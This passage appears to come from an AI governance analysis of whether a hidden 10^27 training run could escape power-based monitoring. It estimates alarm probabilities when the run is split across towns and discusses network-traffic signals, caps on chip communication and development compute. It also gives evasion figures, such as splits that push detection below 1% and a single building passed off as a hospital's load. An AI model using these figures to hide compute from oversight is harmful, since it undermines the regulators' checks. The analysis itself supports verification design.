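Hiding a 10²⁷ run on H100s by spreading it over many towns would be much harder. If a violator divided the 380 MW among 1,000 of the 9,100 towns, each of those towns would have about 290 chips. If the towns' errors are normal and independent, the chance of an alarm in at least one of them would be about 69% in the first month. With 2,000 towns, it would still be about 18%. If the errors really were independent, a test on the total for all the towns would also detect the run, at about 14σ.

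More efficient chips would change this result. After a 110-fold gain, the same run would need 3.4 MW. If that load were split among ten towns, close to the number of sites in Epoch AI's example, the chance of an alarm at any of them in a month would be less than 1%. Under Epoch AI's slower hardware trend, the run would need 13 MW and would have to be split among about 40 towns to have a similar chance of escaping detection.

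Distributing a training run could also expose the violator through its network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips normally exchange data during training over the site's internal network, where outsiders cannot see it. Dividing the run among towns would send some of this data over longer links, where an intelligence agency might notice it, though training methods that need less communication would produce less of this traffic.

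Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how fast declared chips can communicate with the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an external link too slow for training. A violator could not then add declared chips to a hidden training run and would have to hide every chip the run used.

Developing a model also takes more computing than its final training run. At the three companies that Ostrovsky lists, including OpenAI, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of research computing. A hidden project that had to develop its own methods might therefore need at least four times the computing in the table. But its experiments could be small and run at different sites, and it would need fewer of them if it copied published methods.

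A violator who paid for the electricity would not need to divide the run, because after the 110-fold gain a 10²⁷ run would fit in a single building whose power use could be mistaken for a large hospital's.
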